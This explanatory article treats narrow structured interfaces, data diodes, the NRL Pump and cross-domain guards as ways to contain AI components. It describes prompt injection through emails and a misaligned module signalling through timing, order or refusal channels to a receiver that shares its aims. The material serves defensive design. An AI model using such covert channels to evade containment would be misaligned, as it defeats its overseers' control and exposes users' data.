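# Narrow structured interfaces between AI components as a containment strategy

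## What a narrow interface is and how much can pass through it

A narrow structured interface is a connection between two parts of a computer system that carries only messages of a fixed form: a yes or no, a number within a range, or one choice from a short list. Engineers use them to limit the damage that a part they do not fully trust can do. Secure networks have relied on the idea for decades, in data diodes (hardware that lets data travel only one way) and cross-domain guards (devices that check each message passing between two networks against a policy). Since 2023, researchers have also proposed and tested such interfaces between language models.

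*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A user asks an AI assistant to read the top three emails in a mailbox and, if one of them requests a meeting, to create the calendar event. A quarantined language model reads the emails but cannot act, while a privileged model chooses the actions without seeing the emails. The quarantined model's handoff to the privileged model is a single yes-or-no field stating whether a meeting was requested. If the answer is yes, the privileged model orders a second reading, and the software copies the date, time and participants into the calendar tool without showing them to the privileged model. A stranger who sends an email can therefore still influence what the calendar entry contains, but has only one bit of influence over what the assistant decides to do.

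The arrangement is a defence against prompt injection, in which text placed in material a model reads makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attack works because the assistant's software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned into one string, and feeds the whole string to the model at each step. The model may therefore obey instructions in an email to forward private mail to an outside address, because they are in the same string as the user's real request. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines prompt injection precisely by comparing two agents. The reference agent carries out its plan and never finds a command in its data. The other follows the same plan, except that a piece of its data may turn into a tool call. The two agents behave identically if no data ever parses as a command.

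### Secrecy and integrity

An interface can protect secrecy, which concerns what gets out, and integrity, which concerns what gets in and influences action. For an assistant that handles email, secrecy means that private mail does not reach a stranger, and integrity means that the stranger's mail does not determine what the assistant does. A typical prompt injection breaks integrity in order to break secrecy.

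Costa and colleagues use labels attached to data to track confidentiality and integrity. Combining data can reduce the number of people allowed to read it and increase the number who could have influenced it. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dora may read another. Only Ben and Carl may read a text that combines the two. If these are instead the people who may *write* each document, all four could have contributed to the combined text, so anyone relying on it has to trust all four.

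A device can protect either secrecy or integrity without protecting the other. A data diode that only lets data into a secret network keeps secrets from leaving through it, but a malicious file can still enter. The AI proposals mostly aim to protect integrity, while much of the theory they draw on came from work on secrecy.

### The confinement problem and covert channels

Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) named the problem of how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program sends the data to nobody but the customer. A bad program can harm the customer by doing its job wrongly, which at least leaves wrong outputs as evidence, or by leaking the data to the program's owner, which generally leaves no sign.

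In one of Lampson's examples, a program's owner must get a copy of the customer's bill for the service, and the program can encode the customer's data in it. Restricting the form of the bill, which in effect makes it a narrow structured interface, cuts the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". Eliminating the leak takes more far-reaching measures.

A covert channel passes information through something not meant to carry it. Lampson's example is the load on a shared computer: one program varies how often it moves pages of memory to and from disk, and a second program running at the same time detects the effect on the machine's performance. The signal is noisy, but a suitable code can get a message through as long as the effect is not zero. Many covert channels are timing channels, which Shmatikov describes in his lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, as transmitting information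 by when something happens rather than by what happens.

Later writers drew the boundary differently. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) lists five definitions and adds the one in the US Defense Department's evaluation criteria, which covers any channel that lets a process transfer information in violation of the security policy. Under that definition, data hidden in a bill can count as covert, whereas Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel. A signal from one program to another is covert if the policy forbids all contact between them, but may be legal if the policy lets less secret programs send messages to more secret ones. The Defense Department's criteria required builders of systems in the higher classes to identify covert channels and determine the maximum rate at which each could leak information.

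Lampson also proposed three rules for confining a program. The program must keep no memory between calls, and any program it calls must be trusted or confined as well. The customer must also be able to determine everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would compute the bill from published prices. Enforcing this last rule on covert channels may require slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic, which is inefficient. Lampson mentioned a more efficient alternative for customers who can accept some leakage, which is to limit how much the channels can carry. Narrow interfaces apply this limit to the legitimate channel.

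### Noninterference

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, instead defined what must not happen, whatever the channel. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. For example, if the commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F do not interfere with a certain user, then none of them can change what that user reads from F. If F did not exist at the start, the system will always report to this user that it does not exist, even after somebody else has created it.

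The definition doubles as a test. Take the full sequence of commands, w, and strike out all those that the first group gave. Run the system again from the beginning with the shortened sequence, purge(w). For every possible w and every user u in the second group, the outputs must match:

output(w, u) = output(purge(w), u)

The mailbox assistant fails this test by design, because the calendar may look different if the day is rerun without the stranger's email. Almost any useful interface fails in the same way, and an AI agent held to strict noninterference could do little. Costa and colleagues reject strict noninterference as too restrictive for their own system because, in practice, it would stop the agent from calling any tool with publicly visible effects after calling one that may read something secret.

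Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, developed a version of noninterference that fits narrow interfaces better. The main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, while the header goes through a separate component, the bypass, because the network's switches need to read it. The policy allows information to pass from the unencrypted side to the network side only through these two components. Rushby treats what the two components must do as a separate problem. For narrow interfaces this is the main problem, because containment depends on how little the bypass can carry while the system still works.

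### Counting the bits

If a field has n allowed values, the receiver can distinguish at most n messages, so each message carries at most log₂ n bits. A series of k messages can take at most nᵏ forms, so it carries at most k × log₂ n bits. A field with 8 values therefore carries at most 3 bits per message and 3,000 bits over 1,000 messages. That is 375 bytes, or about sixty words of English at one byte per character. If a message has several fields, their bits add up, so an 8-value field and a yes/no field together allow 16 combinations and carry at most 4 bits.

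| Field | Distinguishable values | Bits per message, at most | Bits over 1,000 messages, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Yes, no, or a visible refusal | 3 | 1.58 | 1,585 |
| One of eight choices | 8 | 3 | 3,000 |
| One of eight choices, or a visible refusal | 9 | 3.17 | 3,170 |
| Whole number from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 | 6,658 |
| Text of any length | no limit | no limit | no limit |

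These figures are maximums. If one email in twenty asks for a meeting and the quarantined model reports accurately, its yes-or-no answer carries only about 0.29 bits on average, because the receiver could have guessed "no" and usually been right. Containment analysis should still use the maximum, because a hostile sender can choose its answers to use the field's full capacity. A low bit count also doesn't guarantee low harm, since a single "yes" can release a payment.

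The rows with a refusal follow an argument in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026), which applies the formula to language models' tool calls. Metere places a small deterministic program between the model and its tools. The program maps every call either to one of d declared capabilities or to a denial. An observer can therefore distinguish at most d + 1 outcomes, which limits each call to log₂(d + 1) bits. Processing a message can't add information to it (the data-processing inequality), so the limit holds for any model, even one an attacker controls. However, it covers only which capability the call requests. A call to send an email also contains the email's text, so the limit applies to the whole call only if the arguments are fixed too.

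The formula counts only what the designer thought to count, and refusals are just one example of what it can miss. A reply that can arrive in any of four distinguishable time slots can carry two bits in its timing, in addition to its content. Order can carry information too. If the quarantined model reads ten emails and may return its ten labelled yes/no answers in any order, the answers carry at most 10 bits, but their order can carry almost 22 more because there are 10! possible orders. A designer can close these gaps by releasing messages at set intervals and in a set order, and by replacing every refusal or error with one of the allowed values. Not every system closes them all. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for their system does not cover what an observer can infer from the order of tool calls, and their model leaves out timing and the length of network packets.

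### Schemas and constrained decoding

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it may write something else even when told to answer only yes or no. To enforce a format, developers first write a schema, a machine-checkable description of the fields a message may have and the values each may take. Schemas are usually written in JSON Schema, which describes messages in JSON, a common format made up of named fields.

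The second step is constrained decoding, which providers also sell as "structured outputs". Before each token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software uses the schema and the text so far to work out which tokens could still lead to a valid message. It sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero, and the model chooses from the rest. After the name of the meeting field, the only tokens left are those that can begin "true" or "false". According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), software can compute the permitted tokens once per schema and then look them up, so the restriction adds negligible delay.

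*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six implementations of constrained decoding on nearly 10,000 schemas, most of them from real software. The best supported twice as many schemas as the worst. The commercial ones, from OpenAI and Google, accepted comparatively few but were very reliable on those they accepted. Constrained decoding could speed up generation by 50% and raised accuracy on the tested tasks by up to 4%, so a required format need not make a model slower or less accurate.

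The providers' documentation describes exceptions to the schema guarantee. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* both warn that a refusal, or an answer cut off at the length limit, may not fit the schema. Anthropic does not enforce minimum and maximum values for numbers. It also does not guarantee the capitalization of fixed choices, so a list of eight can produce more than eight distinct strings unless the receiver ignores case, as the documentation advises. The schema does not constrain the reasoning the model writes before its answer, so a developer must keep that text away from the privileged model. OpenAI does enforce number ranges, and its documentation gives a temperature between −130 and 130 as an example. That field would have 261 values, or about 8 bits, if it were restricted to whole numbers, but the example permits decimals, so it can carry more. An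 ordinary program can handle most of these cases by checking each message after the model has finished and substituting a default for anything outside the list of permitted values.

A schema can also be strict without being narrow. In one of Anthropic's examples, a model turns a customer's email into four fields: a name, an address, the product plan of interest, and whether the customer wants a demonstration. The last is a yes/no value, but the other three are free-text strings, each of which could hold an injected instruction.

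No schema checks whether a message is true. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) tested handoffs between agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. With structured handoffs, an injection raised the share of runs in which the system went ahead unsafely from 56.2% to 79.2%. With signed lists of requirements, the share was lower but still rose, from 14.6% to 37.5%. The failures came from the step in which a model extracted the requirements. Of the signed lists, 62.5% lacked the correct requirement or contained an altered one, and the signature authenticated the attacker's version. Unsigned lists did about as well as signed ones. A later check did help by catching violations of requirements that the injection had not altered, and it led the system to abstain in 41.7% of runs.

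### Compromised and misaligned modules

The quarantined model in the mailbox example is a module, one AI component of a larger system. If it reports a meeting request that does not exist, it may have made a mistake. It may also be compromised, meaning that an outsider has taken over its behaviour, for instance through an email. Or it may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, without an outside attacker. The false "yes" looks the same in all three cases, and the ceiling of log₂ n bits still holds because it does not depend on any assumption about the sender.

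The two threats differ a good deal in other respects. The author of a malicious email has to get text in front of the quarantined model and, to steer the privileged model as well, has to get instructions across the interface, which is impossible if the interface is a yes/no field. A misaligned module can give false answers even about ordinary mail, and it can be accurate for months and then wrong on the one occasion that matters. If developers run the same model on both sides of the interface, the receiver may share the sender's aims, and a single bit might then be enough of a signal. Lampson's rule against memory makes it harder for a misaligned module to spread a longer message over many calls, but it does not stop an outside attacker from planning a series of emails.

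Older security research began with something close to the harder case, a misaligned module. Lampson's customer uses a program that may have been hostile from the start, and the National Computer Security Center wrote about confining Trojan horses, programs with a hidden malicious function. Research on language models has mostly started from the easier case, a module compromised by hostile data. Costa and colleagues list the language models themselves among the trusted parts of their system, and their attacker controls only the data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. They tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, by pairing the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks with 36 injection tasks. Most AI experiments with narrow interfaces also test only compromised modules, so a low attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve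 the attacker's goal, is evidence about hostile emails and web pages. The capacity limit still applies to a misaligned module, but there is much less experimental evidence about what such a module could do within it.

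## Data diodes and the Network Pump

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction but does not restrict its form. Data crosses in that direction at full speed, up to 25 gigabits per second in one current product. A computer on the sending side receives nothing back, whatever happens on the receiving side. In the capacity formula, the reverse direction is therefore a field with one possible value, so its capacity is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

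### How a diode works

An ordinary optical link has a transceiver at each end that both sends and receives light. In an optical data diode, one end can only send and the other can only receive. *Security Target OPSWAT NetWall Optical Diode* (Fernández Otero, 2024) describes a commercial diode made of two appliances with separate power supplies, connected by an optical cable. The sending transceiver has a laser but lacks the optics and circuitry to receive, while the receiving transceiver has a light sensor but lacks the parts to transmit. An attacker who controlled all the software on both appliances still could not send light back.

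Most network software can't use such a link directly because it expects replies. A program that opens a TCP connection, the usual kind on the internet, waits for an answer before it sends any data. Diode makers therefore supply proxy software for both sides. In OPSWAT's product, a program called a connector communicates with machines on the sending network in their own protocol, such as Modbus for industrial equipment or SMTP for email. It passes the data to a sending module, which strips out the network addresses and transmits the rest over the fibre. The receiving module builds new headers, and a second connector delivers the data on the other network. Machines on each network have a normal two-way connection, but only with the connector on their own side.

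The main drawback of a diode is that the sender gets no acknowledgements. On an ordinary link, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender repeats whatever is missing. OPSWAT's sending connector numbers its messages so that the receiving connector can detect and report a gap, but the report can't go back through the diode. The product can reduce losses by retransmitting data and using a second cable, but Fernández Otero states that the one-way rule comes with no guarantee of delivery. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, add that if the receiving computer crashes, the sender can't detect the crash and may keep sending.

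### Origins and the two uses

Data diodes came out of defence work. Most secure systems of the time followed the Bell–LaPadula rule, which lets information move from a less secret security domain (Low) to a more secret one (High) but never back. Kang and Moskowitz describe a method called blind write-up, in which Low writes into High's memory and receives no reply. In *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One Way Communication Systems*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues (1997) present a one-way fibre link as the simple way to do this between two networks, but say its problem is that it is unreliable.

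In the 1990s, Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation built a diode into a system named Starlight. A switch at the user's desk sent keystrokes either to the secret computer or to a less secret network. The diode carried the less secret network's display to a window on the secret computer. The user could work on both networks from one desk, but the secret computer itself had no path for sending data to the less secret network.

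Industrial operators use the same hardware in the opposite direction. For example, people who live downstream of a dam need to know how much water it is releasing, and the dam's floodgate controls depend on the same measurement. A diode that points outward lets the operator publish the reading but prevents anyone outside from sending commands to the gates through the link. In 2013 a French working group led by the national cybersecurity agency ruled out firewalls between the most critical industrial networks, such as railway switching, and less critical ones, and allowed only one-way devices.

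A data diode that only lets data into a secret network protects the network's secrecy but not its integrity. A diode that only lets data out of an industrial plant protects the plant's integrity, and the operator wants to share the outgoing readings anyway. The diode helps the plant more because it removes the main danger, which is tampering from outside. An AI assistant that reads strangers' emails is more like the secret network, because untrusted data has to reach the part that acts, so a diode would not protect it from prompt injection.

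### What a Common Criteria evaluation covers

Buyers can't easily check a maker's claims, so many governments rely on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The maker writes a security target, which lists the parts to be evaluated, the threats they counter and the assumptions made about their surroundings. An independent laboratory examines the product against this document, and a national body certifies the result.

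The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1, evaluators mostly test whether the functions work as described. At EAL4 they also examine the design and the source code, and at EAL7 the maker must supply a formally verified design. The level indicates how thoroughly evaluators check the maker's claims, not how much those claims cover, so a product can reach a high level even if its maker claims very little about it.

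OPSWAT's security target claims EAL4 with three additions. The most demanding is an advanced vulnerability analysis, meant to confirm that the product resists attackers with high skill and resources. The other two cover security during development and the handling of reported flaws. The product is meant to enforce a one-way flow. The sending module may read from its own network and transmit to the receiving module, which may write to the network on its side. The receiving module may not transmit to the sending module, and the sending module may not receive from it.

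Much of the product lies outside the evaluated boundary:

| Part | What it does | Inside the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Modified optical transceivers | Send light on one side, receive it on the other | Yes |
| Sending and receiving modules' software | Prepares data for the fibre and unpacks it | Yes |
| Connectors | Handle industrial protocols, email and so on | No |
| Web interface and command line | Let administrators log in and change settings | No |
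| Configuration database | Stores the settings | No |
| Fibre cards and optical cable | Carry the signal | No |

This division makes sense for a one-way guarantee, because an attacker who broke into the web interface might stop or redirect transfers but could not add the missing parts to a transceiver. However, the connectors have to interpret seven protocols, some of them complicated, and a malformed message could do damage there. A certificate for the evaluated parts would not show how safely the connectors handle such messages.

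The target also assumes that the diode is the only connection between the two networks, that the equipment sits in a secure room, and that the administrators with access to it are not malicious. The guarantee does not cover data carried between the networks on a memory stick.

### Harmful content in the permitted direction

OPSWAT's target includes the threat that an attacker on the sending network compromises a machine on the receiving network. Fernández Otero answers that one-way flow "mitigates the majority of attacks", because most attacks need feedback from the machine under attack. This is plausible for an intruder who explores a network step by step and adjusts to what comes back. But a malicious file that works unaided needs no feedback, and the diode will deliver it like any other file. The target gives no figures for how many attacks need feedback.

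A diode does not judge content. Operators who need that put a cross-domain guard or another filter next to it.

### Why acknowledgements leak

Some applications need acknowledgements. In 1993, the US Naval Research Laboratory wanted to copy data from a Low database to a High one. This required acknowledgements because an undetected lost update would leave the two databases mismatched.

One compromise is to let data travel from Low to High and only acknowledgements travel back. Even if every acknowledgement has the same content, a program in High can encode a message in the delays, because it determines when each one leaves. Kang and Moskowitz analysed the worst case, in which a Trojan horse in High leaks data and an accomplice in Low measures the delays. This corresponds to a misaligned module whose receiver shares its aims.

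Suppose that the shortest possible delay is τ ticks of the system clock, and that the Trojan horse uses a delay of τ for a 0 and 2τ for a 1. Let N(k) be the number of different signals that take exactly k ticks. The last symbol took either τ or 2τ, so

N(k) = N(k − τ) + N(k − 2τ)

This rule generates the Fibonacci numbers, so N grows by a factor of about 1.618 every τ ticks. The channel therefore carries log₂(1.618)/τ bits per tick, or about 0.69/τ. With more than two delays to choose from, the Trojan horse can raise the rate towards 1/τ. No acknowledgement can take less time than the system's fixed communication overhead, O, so Kang and Moskowitz took 1/O bits per tick as the worst case.

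### How the Pump works

The Pump is a trusted device that sits between Low and High. It handles a message in four steps:

1. Low sends the message to the Pump and keeps a copy.
2. The Pump puts the message in a buffer, a queue with room for n messages. After a delay, it sends Low an acknowledgement, and Low deletes its copy.
3. The Pump sends the message to High, and sends it again if no acknowledgement arrives.
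4. When High acknowledges the message, the Pump deletes it and records how long High took.

The Pump now sends Low's acknowledgements, so a program in High can't directly control their timing while the queue has room. Once the queue is full, the Pump can't accept another message until High takes one, so High's timing again affects when Low receives an acknowledgement. Ogurtsov and colleagues therefore list a simpler design, with a buffer but no controlled delays, as having a large covert channel.

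The Pump addresses this by keeping the queue from filling up. It averages High's last m response times and makes Low wait about that long, on average, for each acknowledgement. A shorter wait would let Low send messages faster than High removes them, which would fill the queue, and a longer wait would leave High idle. When there is no Trojan horse, the rule barely reduces performance, because Low gains little by sending faster than High can read. A Trojan horse that slows its responses in order to signal raises the average, which delays later acknowledgements and slows its own channel.

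The Pump also adds a random delay to each acknowledgement. Its mean, A, makes up the difference between the target and the waiting that happens anyway:

A = H − O − q × s

Here H is the average of High's last m response times, O is the fixed overhead, q is the probability that the queue is full, and s is the average wait for a space when it is. The Pump draws the delay from an exponential distribution, in which longer delays are rarer but any length is possible. Kang and Moskowitz rejected a distribution with a fixed maximum because a Trojan horse could wait longer than that maximum, and its accomplice would then know for certain that the delay was a signal.

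### The limit on the timing channel

Kang and Moskowitz considered three ways in which the two Trojan horses might still communicate. They concluded that none could send more than one bit per mτ ticks, because every attempt to send a clear signal disturbs the average over the last m messages. If m is at least as large as the buffer size n, the worst case is

1 / (n × O) bits per tick

This bound is one nth of the worst case without these measures, so a designer can reduce the leak by making the buffer bigger. The bound is less well supported for one of the three strategies, in which High signals only by shifting the average and doesn't try to fill the queue. Kang and Moskowitz did not fully analyse this case, but wrote that they "feel" the bound still holds.

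Policy determined how much leakage was acceptable. The US Defense Department's 1985 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, include a guideline on covert channels. It treats a channel of more than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth, because many computer terminals of the period ran at about that speed, and channels below 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. Where possible, a system should also be able to audit the use of any channel that can exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds.

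For example, with an overhead of 10 milliseconds, a connection without the Pump's protections could leak up to 100 bits per second. By the Pump's formula, a buffer of 100 messages reduces this to 1 bit per second, and a buffer of 1,000 reduces it to 1 bit every 10 seconds. A designer could also meet the guideline by sending fewer acknowledgements, but Kang and Moskowitz point out that this slows the connection even when nobody is attacking it.

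Later work refined the estimate. Ogurtsov and colleagues called the Pump "very hard to analyze" and proposed a version that leaks at most one bit every T seconds. Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, including Kang and Moskowitz, derived an upper bound on the leakage for certain situations in *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2012). A Trojan horse can keep leaking at some rate above zero if the random delays have a maximum, but can leak only a finite number of bits in total if they have none. Kang and Moskowitz had already noted that a real device must eventually cut off the longest delays, so it is closer to the first case.

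### Why a low rate is not enough

*Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) argues that capacity alone is a poor measure of a channel's danger, because capacity describes the rate at which a channel can carry long messages over a long time, and some secrets are short. At 1 bit per second, a rate at the limit of what the Orange Book accepts, a Trojan horse could leak a 256-bit encryption key in a little over four minutes.

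A channel with zero capacity can still leak data. Suppose the first bit takes 1 tick to send and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits then takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero as n grows. Yet the first four bits arrive without error in 15 ticks. A channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

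Moskowitz and Kang propose a "small message criterion" to go with the capacity limit. The system's owner would specify how long a leaked message may be, and how quickly and how accurately it may leak, with tighter limits for more sensitive data. They leave the numbers to be chosen for each system. The criterion also suits narrow interfaces between AI modules, where a single wrong "yes" can do harm.

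Noise can reduce a field's capacity below its maximum of log₂ n bits, but it can also slow the system down. Moskowitz and Kang examined a database in which a Low user's update goes through only if every user with a higher-level copy of the data agrees. The Low user sees only "commit" or "abort", but a Trojan horse in High can send a message by choosing whether to veto. The system can add noise by making other users abort at random. If 15 users each abort with probability p, a legitimate update needs 1/(1 − p)¹⁵ attempts on average, or about 5 when p is 0.1 and about 211 when p is 0.3. The Pump avoids most of this slowdown because its delays follow the speed at which High is already working.

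### From the first design to a working device

*A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended the design from one sender and one receiver to a network. Several connections shared the device, so it also had to divide its capacity fairly and prevent one user from blocking the others.

*Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (Kang, Moore and Moskowitz, 1997) describes how the Pump's designers kept the trusted part small. As in OPSWAT's diode, proxy programs on each network translate between ordinary applications and the device. These "wrappers" sit outside the trusted part, so an operator can replace them without weakening the protection of High's secrets. However, only applications that need no reply from High beyond a bare acknowledgement can use the Pump.

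Inside the Pump, one software process communicates with Low during a transfer and another communicates with High. They share three items in memory: a buffer that carries messages upwards, and a moving average and a count of buffered messages, which are the only information that passes downwards. This interface is also narrow, so reviewers can examine two values instead of a whole program. An administrator must also register every permitted connection in advance. The Pump ignores requests from unregistered programs, which keeps a Trojan horse in Low from probing to learn which programs exist in High.

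The Pump can still leak information because it has to notify Low when a connection fails. A Trojan horse in High could therefore signal by breaking connections on purpose. Kang and colleagues limit this by enforcing a minimum time before a connection can reopen and by auditing connections that fail often. They estimate the remaining leak at roughly one bit per connection in each minimum period. With 10 connections and a one-minute minimum, for example, the leak would be about 10 bits a minute, or one bit every 6 seconds. That exceeds the rate of one bit every 10 seconds at which the Orange Book calls for auditing, even if the timing channel is well below that rate.

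The Pump took about a decade to enter service. Before the Navy could certify it, it needed a Common Criteria protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements for a type of product. Holmgren and Rich (2003) drafted one in *Metric Methodology for the Creation of Environments and Processes*. The laboratory finished the hardware version in January 2004, according to *The Pump*, a set of slides by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck. This version had one processor for Low and another for High, and a battery that let it save undelivered messages during a power failure. The Navy accredited the Pump as a component of larger cross-domain systems. At the time of the slides, about 60 Pumps, priced at $3,000 each, were in use at Defense Department sites.

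## Cross-domain guards and how the United States certifies them

A cross-domain guard checks the content of each message and passes on only what a policy allows, which a data diode or the Pump does not do. Governments need guards because information sometimes has to move from a High network to a Low one, which the Bell–LaPadula rule forbids. Loughry (2014), in *Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems*, writes that such systems exist "to violate security policy in a controlled manner". A guard is a deliberate opening between two networks, like the bypass in Rushby's encryption device, and its filters have to determine what may pass through, a problem Rushby set aside.

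Guards check messages going up to High for malware and messages coming down for secrets. *A High-assurance, Virtual Guard Architecture* (Heckman, Schell and Reed, 2012) describes two ways to protect secrets. A guard can search for forbidden words, or it can produce a sanitised version of the data. For example, the US government may release summaries soon after a census but must withhold the raw data for 72 years. Both methods often need a human reviewer, because software can't always tell whether a text contains anything sensitive.

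Radiant Mercury is a widely used US government guard whose users have included the Navy, the Air Force and the Army's Blue Force Tracking programme. In *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*, Arnold (2016) considered it for an Army project that needed logistics data from unclassified networks. Radiant Mercury can carry properly marked data both ways, but the Army's Intelligence and Security Command had apparently certified it only for transfers into classified networks. Arnold expected it to be difficult to certify for transfers out of them.

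### One message through a guard

Suppose that a High network tracks vehicles and sends a partner's Low network one position report a minute. The guard between them might apply these rules:

| Field | What the schema allows | What the release policy adds |
|---|---|---|
| Marking | One of the official classification labels | Only the label that permits release to the partner |
| Vehicle | One of 500 registered numbers | Only vehicles in the joint exercise |
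| Latitude and longitude | Numbers within range, to three decimal places | Only positions inside the exercise area |
| Time | An hour and a minute | Nothing older than ten minutes |
| Status | One of four codes | No further limit |

The guard first ends the incoming connection, much as a diode's proxy software does, and keeps only the report, so an attack in the packet headers goes no further. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) calls this a protocol break. For example, a guard may receive data over TCP and retransmit it over UDP, a simpler protocol that expects no replies. Isode's *Boundary Guards* describes a product, M-Guard, that leaves most of this work to servers on either side. The servers turn standard protocols into two one-way flows of XML, a text format that labels each piece of data with a named tag. They must also make each message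 fit an agreed profile. M-Guard only enforces that profile, which keeps the complicated software out of the guard.

Next, the guard parses the report, working out where each field begins and ends. This step is risky because the parser is a program, and a malformed message may exploit a bug in it. Becrypt (2026) describes a product in which a hardware module first checks that the message is well-formed XML, and a second stage then checks whether the content makes sense for the application that will receive it. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes a similar split. One server reduces the content to simple data structures, and a chip with fixed checking logic verifies them before the server on the far side receives anything.

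The guard then compares each field with the schema. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB (2025), lists checks on data format and on whether each field falls within its permitted range. A latitude of 95 or a fifth status code would fail. Guards block by default, so a field that isn't in the schema fails too.

The release policy covers reports that fit the schema but that the partner should not see. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that fixed-format messages include a classification field, which the guard compares with what the destination may receive. Doubtful cases can go to a person. In the Air Force's ISSE guard, the filters move a suspect file from the transfer queue to a reviewer's inbox, according to CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre. Each path through that guard can have its own policy.

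If the report passes, the guard writes a new one from the approved values, leaving out any stray comments, unusual spacing and odd encodings. Rebuilding can also reduce how much information the message can carry. By the capacity formula, the schema above allows about 57 bits per report once the marking is fixed. Rounding both coordinates to two decimal places, or roughly a kilometre, removes almost 7 bits. At one report a minute, the remaining 51 or so bits come to nearly 1 bit per second, before the release policy narrows the fields further. A Trojan horse in High could use all of this capacity only by sending false reports, which the partner might notice.

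Finally, the guard opens a new connection on the far side, delivers the report and records the transfer in a log. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says unsuccessful transfers should give Low no security-related feedback. This removes the visible refusal that would otherwise add a value to every field. A guard should also monitor the size and number of messages and raise an alarm or block traffic that arrives at an unusual time. If a component fails, the usual rule is to block everything until the guard can work securely again. Where users need the data more than secrecy, the operator may prefer to raise an alert and switch to another method.

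### Why office documents are harder to check

A reviewer can read the whole schema for the position report in a few minutes, but a word-processor file may contain text, images, fonts, small programs called macros, and other embedded files. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that as data becomes more complex, the software that checks it becomes harder to trust, and the risk of leaks and malware rises. Limiting the types of data a guard accepts is therefore an important part of its specification.

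Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* describes a linear pipeline for fixed-format messages, in which separate filters run one after another. Complex files instead go through recursive decomposition. The guard breaks a file into simpler elements, such as the text and images in a document, and keeps breaking those down until standard filters can inspect each one.

Content disarm and reconstruction software takes a file apart, removes every element that doesn't conform to the specification for that file type, and assembles a clean copy. It can also convert the file to another format that keeps the useful information but changes the underlying bytes. Many malicious files rely on an exact arrangement of bytes to trigger a bug in the program that opens them, so a rebuilt file may be harmless even if nobody recognised the attack. Where this is possible, the Australian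 Cyber Security Centre considers it more effective than traditional malware detection. John Meyer, an executive at the contractor Arcfield, points out in Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity* that a cleaned document can continue to its recipient, while a quarantined one is held back.

The software that parses files is exposed to whatever they contain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends resetting it between sessions, which resembles Lampson's rule against memory. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus draws on a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to recommend a more basic remedy. Designers should model each format down to the exact bytes transmitted and generate the parser automatically from that model, because programmers make mistakes when they write parsers by hand.

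Rebuilding does less to stop leaks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data, so a guard that handles complex files can reduce the capacity of these hidden channels but is unlikely to eliminate them. Human reviewers are bad at spotting hidden content without technical help, and they get worse as documents become longer or more frequent. They can also be too strict. Arnold mentions anecdotal evidence that whenever security officers are unsure, they hold back data that may well be unclassified.

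Another limit of reconstruction is that it does not stop prompt injection. It aims to preserve a document's meaning, and a language model responds to meaning. An emailed instruction for an assistant to forward private mail is ordinary text, so a perfectly rebuilt copy of the email would still contain it. To stop the attack at the interface, a designer has to remove the free text altogether, as in the position report.

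### Redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable

American guard designers summarise their main rules as RAIN, which Owl Cyber Defense spells out as redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable.

Redundancy means that a message has to get past more than one filter, so a fault in one filter isn't enough to let a bad message through the guard. This helps little unless the filters fail independently. If two image filters each miss one malicious file in a hundred and their mistakes are unrelated, only one malicious file in 10,000 gets past both. If both use the same faulty software library, a file that exploits the fault gets past both every time. The US government's catalogue of security controls therefore defines independence in terms of code. myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, which reproduces the control, gives the example of two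 JPEG filters that use different vendors' JPEG libraries, and also calls for separate system processes. By this standard, two copies of one language model would make a poor pair of filters, since a text that gets past one copy would probably get past the other.

The other two rules are that a guard must apply its filters to every message, including those from senders it has accepted before, and must leave no path around the filters. Encryption would provide one such path, so the Australian Cyber Security Centre says that a guard should decrypt and inspect encrypted messages. An administrator could also bypass the filters by tampering with the hardware, so physical and personnel controls matter as well.

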